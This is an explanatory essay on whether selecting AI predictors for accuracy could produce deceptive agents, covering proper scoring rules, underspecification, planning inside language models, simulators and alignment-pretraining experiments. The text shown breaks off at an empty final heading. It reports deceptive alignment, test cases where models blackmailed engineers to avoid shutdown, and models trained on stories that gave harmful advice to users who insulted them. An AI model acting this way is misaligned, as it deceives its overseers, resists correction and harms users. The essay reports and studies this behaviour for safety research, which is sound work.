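# Selecting AI models for predictive accuracy and the risk of producing deceptive agents

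## Predictors, accuracy scores and what selection leaves open

A predictor is a system that takes a question and returns a probability or a forecast. Examples include weather models and large language models in their first phase of training, when their only task is to assign a probability to each possible next word of a text. Predictors interest people who work on AI safety because they seem to offer the knowledge of a very capable AI system without the dangers of an agent, a system that chooses actions to bring about some goal. A system that only reports probabilities seems to have no goal that lying would serve.

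Developers build a predictor by choosing a measure of accuracy and running an automatic search through an enormous space of possible models for one that scores well. The resulting model may predict well for reasons its developers didn't anticipate. Some researchers worry that it could plan, mislead its users or even pursue a goal of its own while still making highly accurate forecasts. Others think prediction is one of the safest tasks to train a powerful system to do. Much of the disagreement is about what developers score and when they score it.

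The simplest kind of predictor takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. (LawZero is a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025.) Language models instead return the probability that a text continues in a given way. Given the opening of a flat-Earth pamphlet, an excellent language model assigns high probability to false sentences, because such pamphlets contain them.

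### How training picks a model

The candidates are the possible settings of a neural network's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training starts from a random setting. The network answers a small batch of questions whose answers the developers already have, and the training program computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers were. The program then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and moves every weight a small step in that direction. This method is called gradient descent, and a training run repeats the step many times.

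Gradient descent is a form of selection because it moves from settings that predict worse to neighbouring settings that predict better, although it never compares finished models. Developers usually follow it with a cruder round of selection. They save copies of the model during training (checkpoints), test them on held-out questions that were not used in the updates, and keep the best one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the held-out test as a kind of contract that gives some assurance about average performance on future data, provided those data come from the same source as the training set.

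The starting weights and the order of the batches are random, so running the same training process twice yields two different models. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the training process as a probability distribution over whole training runs. This makes it possible to ask how likely the process is to produce a model with some bad property, which is more informative than asking whether it ever could.

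### What a proper scoring rule guarantees

Suppose a predictor reports probability $q$ that it will rain tomorrow. Under the logarithmic score, a very common choice of loss, the report costs $-\ln q$ if it rains and $-\ln(1-q)$ if it stays dry. If the true chance of rain is $p$, the average cost is

$$L(q) = -p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q).$$

Take a true chance of 0.7. The costs below are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

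| Reported chance | Cost if it rains | Cost if it stays dry | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | 1.389 |

It rains on seven days in ten, and on each of those days the forecast of 0.9 receives a smaller penalty than the forecast of 0.7. Its penalty on dry days is so large, however, that it does worse on average, not only than the forecast of 0.7 but also than a constant forecast of 0.5.

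The slope of $L$ is $-p/q + (1-p)/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q = p$, so every other report does worse on average than the true chance. A scoring rule with this property is strictly proper. The excess over the minimum, 0.154 nats for the report of 0.9, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use scores where higher is better. There too, a forecaster does best on average by issuing the distribution from which the observation comes. They add that such rules encourage her to be honest.

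"Honest" is harder to apply to a neural network than to a human forecaster. A human forecaster already has an opinion and decides what to report, whereas gradient descent shapes the report together with whatever corresponds to the opinion. The theorem covers only the reports, and only on scored questions. It also treats $p$ as fixed, so the derivation no longer holds when publishing a forecast changes the probability of the event, as a forecast of a bank run might. Such cases are called performative prediction.

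### Equal scores, different models

The loss is an average over the questions in the dataset, so two models that give the same probabilities on those questions have the same loss, however much they differ on other questions. Which model training produces then depends on other factors, such as the architecture, the random starting weights and the order of the batches.

This matters in practice because models with equal scores can behave differently. D'Amour and colleagues, a large group mostly at Google, took production-grade systems in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, and retrained them while varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that starts off a program's random draws. They then ran stress tests, which probe particular behaviours that the ordinary held-out test doesn't measure. In every application, models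 with practically the same held-out score performed differently on the stress tests. The group calls this problem underspecification.

Underspecification differs from a more familiar failure, in which a model scores well on the training data by relying on a misleading cue. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink markings doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Ink predicted cancer in the data, so the most accurate model had to use it, and every copy would probably share the defect. With underspecification, the copies differ, and a sound model may exist that training does not favor over the others.

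*What Has a Foundation Model Found* (2025) describes an especially clear case of a model predicting accurately without having learned the right physics. The model learned to predict the paths of planets, but when the researchers trained it further to output the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation. The extra training probably wasn't the only reason, because a separate probe of how the model extrapolates also found little trace of Newtonian mechanics.

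However, some evidence suggests that scale may reduce the ambiguity, though unevenly. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared language models that differed only in their seed. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more similar again, while the smaller models' never did. The models agreed sooner and more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones, and a disagreement that occurs once in a million words would barely change an average over words.

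More held-out testing of the same kind will not help either. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained groups of image models constrained to compute different functions from one another, and the models learned predictive features that standard training had ignored. The team concluded that accuracy within the training domain cannot guide the choice of a model for other domains without further assumptions.

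None of these studies found an agent. The failures they found are mundane, but they show that many different models can get a good score. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list some of the things a capable language model might be internally: a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator of human writers, an agent that minimizes its own loss, an agent that maximizes its accuracy over the long run, or a deceptive agent seeking power. They argue that someone who knows only that a model was trained to predict cannot safely do anything with it, since it could behave arbitrarily away from the training data. Yet they are fairly hopeful about predictors, because accuracy is a simple objective and they expect it to be easier to get a model to adopt than any other objective they know of.

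### What counts as deception

Suppose the available data support a 40% chance of rain and a predictor reports 5%. The report may be wrong because the network learned too little about autumn weather. But if the network computed 40% and the system reported 5% because of what the reader would then do, the report is deceptive.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses "deception" only for knowingly giving a person false or misleading information. In *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI*, he imagines a future AI system whose developers reward it whenever the balance of a real bank account goes up, and which learns to send strangers fraudulent emails. The system lies constantly, but it need not know that it is an AI or that anyone is training it.

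Deceptive alignment does require that knowledge. A deceptively aligned model has some other goal, is aware of its own training, and performs well because doing so protects that goal from further updates or gets the model deployed. Byrnes classes this as a special case of deception. If the model is a predictor, every forecast it gives during training may be accurate. It would report the 40%, but give a false impression of why it was reporting accurately.

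An accuracy score therefore penalizes the report of 5% on a scored question, whether the model gave it out of ignorance or on purpose, but gives full marks to a deceptively aligned model.

In real systems, it can be hard to tell a mistake from a lie. Byrnes is unsure whether chatbots that flatter their users do so knowingly or are in some sense sincere. Deep deception is misleading behaviour that arises from individually innocent patterns of thought or from selection itself. It falls outside his definition because it involves no explicit thought of deceiving.

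### Past records and results after release

Suppose a company has two saved versions of a sales forecasting program that predict last year's figures equally well. The company could break the tie by testing both on more records from last year. Neither version's forecasts can change those records, so a version can score better only by matching them more closely.

Or the company could send one version's forecasts to shops in the north and the other's to shops in the south, wait three months, and keep the version with the smaller error. In this test, the forecasts come before the sales and can affect them. If shops stock the amount forecast and discount whatever is left until it sells, sales move toward the forecast. A version whose forecasts influence sales more in this way gains an advantage unrelated to how well it models the market. This can happen without anyone intending to reward influence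 and without either version having a goal.

Bengio and colleagues allow only one of these two procedures. They require that nothing in the loss, the update rule or the choice among checkpoints favour a predictor for the consequences of deploying its answers. Each run trains on a fixed dataset. Developers may add what they observe after release to the dataset for a later run, as one more observation to explain. The predictor can still answer questions about the future, including the effects of its own forecasts, as long as those effects never feed back into its score.

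Bengio and colleagues also want to keep the results of deployment from influencing which future predictors are selected. This is a strict requirement, because ordinary companies do the opposite when they retire a product that disappointed customers and build on one that did well. Developers of chat assistants depart from the requirement more openly by rewarding answers that human raters like, since a rater's approval is an effect of the answer on a person.

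Scoring models only on past records removes the reward for influencing the outcomes they predict. It doesn't help choose between models with equal scores, and a model with a hidden goal could match last year's sales as closely as any other.

### From oracles to LawZero

People hoped for AI systems that only answer questions before today's language models existed. Researchers studying these "oracles", including Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in 2012 and James Babcock and colleagues in 2017, mostly took a superintelligence as given and asked how to contain it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 for "tool AI", software that works out the options and shows them to a person, who then acts. In 2019 attention shifted from containment to the system itself, when *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, warned that training can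 produce a model that is itself an optimizer, with an objective that differs from the training loss. The paper coined the term "deceptive alignment" for one form of this problem and made it harder to assume that a system trained to answer questions would do nothing else.

Bengio's group returned to non-agentic systems in February 2025. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and attach probabilities to its answers, as an alternative to the agents that the leading companies were building. Bengio launched LawZero that June, as Booth (2025) reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*. In *Introducing LawZero*, he said he was responding to evidence of deception, cheating and self-preservation in current frontier models. The following January, he told Fortune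 (2026) that his optimism about a technical solution had risen "by a big margin" within a year.

Bengio and colleagues made the formal argument in the summer of 2026. Most oracle work starts with a finished superintelligence and tries to box it in, but they want to train the system inside the box so that it is unlikely to form preferences in the first place. LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), lists the limits of the paper's argument. The argument rests on assumptions and addresses only hidden goals in the predictor itself, not deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or the safety of any agent built on top of it.

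## Why better prediction can require internal search and planning

A predictor may need to plan even if nobody trains it to, because some questions are hard to answer accurately without trying out possibilities. Suppose a predictor must predict which route a courier will take across a city she knows well. It could store the usual route for every pair of addresses in its training data, or it could generate a few candidate routes, estimate how long each would take, and give the fastest one the highest probability. Generating options, evaluating them and keeping the best is internal search. In this case, it would also work for pairs of addresses that weren't in the training data.

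*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines a mesa-optimizer as a trained model that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. The definition depends on the algorithm the model runs, not on how well its behaviour serves some purpose. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search, because its designer did the searching. An image classifier with a low error rate usually runs no search either.

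### When search beats stored answers

Hubinger and colleagues argue that performing well on any task requires a minimum amount of selection among possible behaviours. They measure selection in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates. This selection can happen in advance, as training tunes the model's rules, or each time the trained model runs, through search.

Suppose a task has $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs completely different behaviour, and training can supply $P$ bits in total. Building a model that can do $x$ bits of search at run time uses up $f(x)$ of them. Training has to spread whatever remains over all $N$ situations, whereas the search applies in full to whichever situation comes up. Each situation therefore receives

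$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits, and training does best with the $x$ that makes this total largest.

Search becomes more useful as the situations a model faces become more varied. Suppose each bit of search takes 100 bits of training and helps in every kind of situation. If there are 10 kinds, using those 100 bits to tune rules instead would give each kind 10 bits, so tuned rules work better. If there are 1,000 kinds, each would get only a tenth of a bit, so search is ten times better.

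The paper presents this as a toy model with questionable assumptions, one of which is that the situations have nothing in common. In practice, a rule learned for one situation often helps with others, which should keep tuned rules competitive for longer than the formula suggests.

A model's weights can also store only a limited amount of information. The solution to a long maze needs a separate instruction for every turn, but a procedure that solves any maze is quite short. If training favors models with short descriptions, it might produce a general maze solver even when the data contain only one maze. Neural networks do tend to learn simple functions, even without an added penalty for complexity.

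Other pressures work against search. Search takes time, and a network that must answer after a fixed number of steps may do better with rules learned in training. Gradient descent also has to build the search procedure through small improvements, and a partial one may not improve the predictions at all. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a collection of tuned rules was generally the better solution for many models of 2019, which took far more computation to train than to run. They also noted that search becomes easier for a model that can save intermediate results. Current language models can do this by writing out their reasoning before they answer, although some of the search then happens in text that people can read.

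### How a more complicated method takes over

A network can contain pieces of several methods at once, and gradient descent strengthens whichever pieces currently reduce the loss. In a small network with little data, a crude rule tends to prevail because it gives better answers than a complicated method carried out badly. As networks and datasets grow, the complicated method becomes reliable enough to outperform the crude rule. Similarly, working through a problem step by step in writing made small language models less accurate and very large ones more accurate.

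Choosing between "a" and "an" can require predicting a later word. In the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is…", the right article depends on the noun that follows it, "accountant". Suppose "an" is correct in a fifth of such sentences. A model that uses only this frequency does best by giving "an" a probability of 20%, for an average loss of 0.50 nats. A model that works out the noun first has almost no loss. So a loss that scores only the next word can still favor a model that considers the word after it. A researcher quoted in *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* makes this argument with "an astronomer" and concludes that even a pure next-word predictor has an incentive to plan on a very small scale.

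Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave sentences like these to five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. All five did well when the correct answer was "a", the more common one. The two smallest models chose "a" every time, and only the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

They then looked for the planned noun inside the models. They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that translate a layer's activity into features that ideally each respond to a single concept. At the word "is", before the model had produced "a" or "an", they found features for nouns such as "accountant". Switching these features off made the models worse at predicting "an", and amplifying them fivefold in sentences where a model had failed made it much better. Neither change had much effect on predicting "a".

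The models with 4 and 8 billion weights also had noun features, but far fewer of them were active when those models got "an" wrong. The smaller models sometimes worked out the answer but still made a grammatical error. In a companion test about counting dogs, models could calculate that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog". This looks a lot like a competition between a simple habit and a look-ahead method that partly exists before it wins. But Hanna and Ameisen compared finished models of different sizes, so their results aren't direct evidence that one method replaces another during training.

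### Predicting people who plan

Predictors often have to predict the behaviour of planners. A strong chess player chooses moves by looking ahead, so a predictor of her next move needs some way of telling which moves look-ahead would favour. It can rely on past games in a familiar opening, but not in a position that nobody has played before. Similarly, a programmer may create a variable because she'll need it thirty lines later, and a negotiator may concede one point to win another.

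Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behaviour might require a process similar to human judgment, including motives for choosing one option over another. They add that a system able to reason about optimization could probably reuse the same machinery to optimize. This could apply even when the questions aren't about people, because people produced most of the data.

The argument holds even if the predictor doesn't copy the planner exactly. Predicting a beginner's chess move takes some idea of which moves the beginner will overlook. A network may also learn to recognise good moves without searching for them, and it's hard to tell from its play alone whether it is searching. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* treats that stage as a prelude to training by self-play, which raised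 the program from professional to superhuman level. Predicting planners evidently taught the network a lot about Go, but we can't tell from its playing strength how much of this was search.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) cites 2024 work by Jenner and colleagues, who found mechanistic evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess-playing network. The network was built to play well, so the result shows that a trained network can look ahead, but not that training it to predict human players would be enough to make it do so.

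### Choosing what to compute

Holden Karnofsky's example of a tool AI was Google Maps, which has no reason to trick the user into taking the route it displays. Gwern argues that agents will displace such tools, partly because customers would rather be taken to their destination than given directions. Gwern also claims that agents will be better at prediction itself, because choosing what to compute next is a decision, and a system that makes such decisions well will predict more accurately.

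These decisions occur at many levels. A network can give more computation to some parts of the input, or compute for longer on a hard case. A training program can choose which examples to learn from next. A larger system can request particular data or run an experiment. In one toy problem that Gwern cites, a learner that receives random examples needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ of them to reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$, but a learner that picks its own examples needs only on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For an error rate of 1%, that's roughly a hundred examples against seven. Picking examples is like guessing a number between 1 and 100 by asking questions that each halve the remaining range.

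Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always decline to act, in which case it is a tool. Gwern notes that the proof requires the agent to have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also compares the best possible systems, which gradient descent may not find.

A bigger difficulty is that "action" here covers both attending to one word more than another, which changes only a network's own calculation, and running an experiment, which changes something outside the system. Gwern sees no sharp boundary between the two, only many layers between an algorithm and its environment, and thinks an algorithm can do more as it models and controls more of those layers. Such control may well make an algorithm more useful. But a system can become more accurate by allocating its own computation well, even if every question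 it faces has a fixed answer that its choices cannot alter. The accuracy gain alone therefore doesn't imply that the system has goals concerning outside events.

Bengio and colleagues answer a version of Gwern's objection in an appendix to their 2026 paper. They accept that a competitive system may have to search databases and gather information. They would leave decisions about when to do so to people or to a scaffold, which is ordinary code around the predictor that people can audit. They would allow tools only when these reduce error on the current question, and the results would enter the predictor only as information. If developers train a component to choose which tools to call, they would have to define its success as a better score on the training objective, not as an effect in the world. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a fully agentic system to later work.

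*The Scientist AI*, a related overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), acknowledges that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system would average over them and have no drive to find an experiment that could decide between them. It would never ask Gwern's well-chosen questions on its own initiative. People or the scaffold could still choose the experiments, and most of the system's knowledge could still come from training on fixed data. Whether this arrangement could keep up with agents trained as a whole is an unsettled empirical question, although AlphaGo's progress through self-play is some evidence for Gwern's view.

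### Planned rhymes in language models

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment on planning inside a language model. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's production models, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, writing the line word by word and looking for a rhyme when it reached the end.

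They traced the computation by replacing parts of the model with a more interpretable network of 30 million features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers then altered features in the original model. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that suppressing "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a powerful habit". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the line ended in "jaguar" when they suppressed the feature for the rhyme itself.

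The planned word also influenced the words that led up to it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. For example, a line about moonlight that had ended in "the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

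This comes close to internal search, since the model has more than one candidate and builds the line towards one of them. It is less clear how the model evaluates the candidates. The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed them. The method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes.

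Later experiments found less planning in most open models. Hanna and Ameisen count something as planning only if an internal representation causes the model to write both a later word and the words that lead up to it. Being able to read a future word from the model's activity isn't enough, because this can be easy even when the model doesn't need a plan, as when it recites 0, 2, 4, 6. When Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen-3 models on 985 opening lines, the larger ones rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme early, but they seldom chose the preceding words to fit it.

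Ma and Rui tested 14 open models from three families. They ran each model on a first line with one rhyme, copied part of its internal state, and inserted the copy while the model was completing a line with a different rhyme. If the copied part carries the plan, the rhyme should change. Copying the state at the rhyming word itself changed the rhyme in most of the models. In one example, a model given the state for "fear" while completing a line that should have rhymed with "fright" wrote "and hoped that someone would appear".

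Transplants at the line break worked in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. Replacing the state of its most effective layer at that point changed the rhyme 63% of the time. The uncertainty interval is wide, from 48% to 78%, because Ma and Rui used just five pairs of prompts. Five attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another, accounted for about 90% of the effect. In the 13 other models, replacing the states of every layer at the line break at once changed the rhyme at most 7% of the time. A simple classifier could still read the coming rhyme from the state at the line break in the largest model of each family, even though most of the models weren't using that information.

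Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because a Llama model with 70 billion weights showed almost no effect at the line break. By contrast, *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The findings may conflict less than they seem to, because Ma and Rui report that the models Maar and colleagues studied mostly kept the relevant information at the rhyming word. A model that uses that word throughout the next line is preparing for a rhyme, but it may never select the line's last word in advance.

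None of the couplet results isolates the effect of training on prediction alone. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial assistant, had further training after learning to predict the next word. Hanna and Ameisen's main experiments used models tuned to follow instructions, and Ma and Rui don't say which versions they tested. Such further training can reward whole answers, so it may have contributed to the planning. There are still good reasons to expect next-word training to produce some planning. When people write couplets, the ending influences the words before it, so a model that anticipates the ending should predict those words better. The model's predictions of later words can also draw on its internal state at the line break, so training adjusts this state partly to improve those predictions. Hanna and Ameisen cite Wu and colleagues (2024) on representations that don't help with the immediate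 next word.

### From search to agency about the world

When Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme, it chooses among words to write a line that rhymes and makes sense. The experiments contain no evidence that its planning takes into account what a reader will do after finishing the poem. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions available to a system) and goal-directedness. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. They hope to build a system with high intelligence, few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

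Their examples suggest that search and preference do not always occur together. A classifier trained in the ordinary way has no preference in their sense, but one whose developers give double weight to errors on one class does, even if it doesn't search. A maze solver may search extensively and have no preference about anything outside the maze. Fornasiere and colleagues count a chess engine as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but that preference covers only the game. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but say it's unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

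In the courier example, an accurate predictor might search through routes to find the one she'll take. To steer her, it would also have to search through the forecasts it could give, work out what she'd do after reading each one, and choose the forecast whose result scored best on some criterion. Someone would then have to show her that forecast. For this to amount to a lasting goal, rather than an odd answer to one question, roughly the same criterion would have to govern the predictor's answers to many different questions.

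On the pessimistic view, a predictor would need few additions to become a deceptive agent. A capable predictor of human behaviour already needs a good model of how people react to what they read. If it also contains a general search procedure, that procedure could serve a goal other than accurate prediction. Fornasiere and colleagues themselves say that developers can easily make a language model goal-directed through scaffolding, instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, and that a model can behave like an agent just by imitating the people in its data.

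Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can represent an agent's goals without adopting them. Their predictor is meant to forecast planning and deception by others as it would anything else. For example, working out how a thief would enter a building doesn't give the predictor a reason to help the thief.

A goal that appears in a model's behaviour may have come from outside the model. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, compares this to a person reading out a misleading script that someone else wrote. The script may deceive the listener, but the strategy belongs to the writer. Similarly, in the couplet experiments, the request for a rhyme came from the prompt. Finding a plan inside the model shows that the model can organise its output around a target, but doesn't show whether it has any targets of its own when no prompt supplies one.

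The disagreement is therefore over where a criterion about the world could come from if nobody puts one in the prompt or rewards one in training.

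## Dishonest answers without a plan: copying human text and rewarding right guesses

A language model could acquire a criterion about the world from its training text. The people who wrote that text had goals, and some of them lied to achieve them. A model that predicts their words well will produce misleading text even if it has no goal of its own. Models also state falsehoods that nobody wrote, and tests that count only right answers encourage this.

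### Predicting what a liar would write

Suppose a swindler in a novel is selling a worthless mine. A buyer asks whether there is gold in it, and the swindler answers, "Plenty." A model that predicted "None" would be right about the mine but would have a higher loss, because the loss depends only on the words in the novel.

What an author would write next can differ from what is true, as in the flat-Earth pamphlet. In an encyclopedia the two mostly agree, which is why text predictors are at all useful for factual questions.

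*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a hypothetical encyclopedia written by three types of author with different beliefs. Each article has a single author, who writes what he or she believes. To predict the rest of an article, a model has to infer from its opening which type of author wrote it. A model that has learned to do this can imitate any of the three types on demand, even though the encyclopedia contradicts itself.

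This kind of inference can make a model less truthful after it sees a falsehood. Suppose 90% of authors are careful and 95% of their statements are true, while the other 10% are unreliable and 40% of their statements are true. Bayes' rule then gives the following predictions for a new document.

| Document so far | Chance that the author is unreliable | Chance that the next statement is true |
|---|---|---|
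| Nothing yet | 10% | 90% |
| One false statement | 57% | 64% |
| Two false statements | 94% | 43% |

The model knows equally much about the subject in every row. It has only learned more about the author.

The author could also be an AI system. People may be tempted to ask a text predictor for a document from the future, such as a paper that solves a problem nobody has solved yet. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues warn that the predictor must then estimate who would have written it, and that a malign superintelligence may be a likely candidate. Suppose the predictor assigns a 1% chance to such a system existing by the paper's date, and the paper is 50 times more likely to appear if it does. Given the paper, the chance rises to about 34%. A later date makes such a system more likely to exist, so a less unusual request is enough for the predictor to start imitating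 a deceptive AI. Unless someone finds a way around this, the method would work only in worlds that were going to turn out well anyway.

### Language models as simulators

The blog post *Janus Simulators* recounts how writers on AI safety argued during the 2010s over whether agents, oracles or "genies", which follow orders, would be the safest design. The pseudonymous writer Janus argued that language models are better described as simulators. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation selections from the work* explains that the model learns to imitate whatever process produced the next word. The characters it produces are called simulacra, and the same network writes both a swindler's lines and the buyer's without favouring either.

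The text so far rarely identifies the writer with certainty, so the model's predictions reflect several possible characters. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes these characters as being in superposition and cautions against treating a chatbot as one well-defined character, fixed when the conversation starts. The word "simulator" describes the model's output and doesn't imply that the network simulates anyone's mind step by step.

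Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply this view to apparent deception by treating it as role-play. This lets them describe the model in words normally used for people without ascribing to it human characteristics that it lacks. The swindler in the novel meets Byrnes's definition of deception because he knows that the mine is worthless, but it is much less clear that the network writing his lines meets that definition.

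The helpful assistant in a commercial chatbot is a character too. Developers create it through post-training, the training that follows text prediction. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), the resulting model is good at predicting what this assistant might say. But the model can drift away from the character, as in one conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, where the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from the pattern associated with the assistant.

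Post-training also builds on what a model learned in pretraining, the stage when it learns to predict text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. In OLMo-3, these directions were present within the first 0.22% of pretraining and remained largely effective for steering the finished chat models.

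### Changing what the model reads about AI

If a model learns its characters from text, then text about AI systems should affect how it plays an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models with 6.9 billion weights each. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the data. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

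The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. They had written synthetic documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios and held back the rest. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action before any assistant training.

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-back scenarios |
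|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% doesn't suggest a strong inclination to misbehave. The extra documents about misaligned AI raised this to 51% and made no difference on the held-back scenarios. The documents about aligned AI had a far larger effect, which carried over to scenarios they didn't cover. The filtered model's results are the best evidence here that ordinary talk about AI makes models more likely to misbehave. But the team trained each version only once, so chance may account for some of the smaller gaps.

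The benefit of the good examples persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away once a model has seen a lot of it.

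They also found that adding good examples only in the last 1% of training worked almost as well. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found nearly the opposite. They inserted short first-person comments by a principled assistant into about 10% of the training documents, then tested the models on moral dilemmas. In a model with 3 billion weights, including the comments from the start cut the rate of risky choices by about 18 percentage points compared with ordinary training. Adding them only near the end gave no improvement. In a smaller model, trained on a fifth as much text, the gain from starting early was only about 2 points.

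Differences between the tests may explain part of the conflict. Tice and colleagues wrote their training documents around scenarios like those in most of their test questions, while Minder and colleagues did not train on anything resembling the dilemmas in their test. The gain in the second study also depended on post-training that matched the character in the comments. Both studies used small models and had them choose between fixed options, which is very different from acting in the world.

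### When a copied character acts

Larger models have taken harmful actions in tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier case study in which models from across the industry, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes took actions such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic believes this behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on self-preservation. In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company added that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. The simplest explanation comes from The Next Web (2026), which says the model continued the story because the test resembled the premise of many stories about cornered AIs.

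This account is plausible for a commercial model with a complicated training history, but Anthropic presents it as a belief. The small models trained by Tice and colleagues are only weak evidence for it, because adding bad examples had so little effect.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) has stronger evidence that fiction can make a model behave badly. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 short stories about people. In 100 of them, someone insults a helpful character, who then starts giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. The training rewarded only accurate prediction of the stories. Another AI system then played a user in ordinary advice conversations with the model. The model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none in which the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations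 in which the user was insulting.

None of the characters was an AI. The model picked up traits more readily from characters who resembled the assistant, so a villain's habits had less influence than those of someone helpful. It could also pick up a preference that no character stated. In one set of stories, a character's body language showed a dislike of spreadsheets, although the advice about them was good. A model trained on these stories became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks.

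A copied character can therefore act as an agent, at least in the sense of making choices that fit a motive. Whether the motive is real is a separate dispute. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* argues that a chatbot that professes a desire for self-preservation is engaged in "mere" role-play, because it has no self worth preserving. But a longer lifetime and a persistent memory could narrow the gap between role-play and a real motive. If the model controls an email account, the engineer receives the same threat whether or not the motive is real.

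The distinction matters more for predicting what the system will do next. A motive that comes from the prompt should disappear when the prompt changes. If further training attaches it to the assistant, as happened with the stories, it will appear in conversations unrelated to fiction. Even then, the model isn't necessarily deceptively aligned, which would mean it had performed well in training in order to protect the motive. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that starts post-training with a better character might be less likely to acquire an unwanted goal and then guard it, but they haven't tested this.

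### Rewarding right guesses

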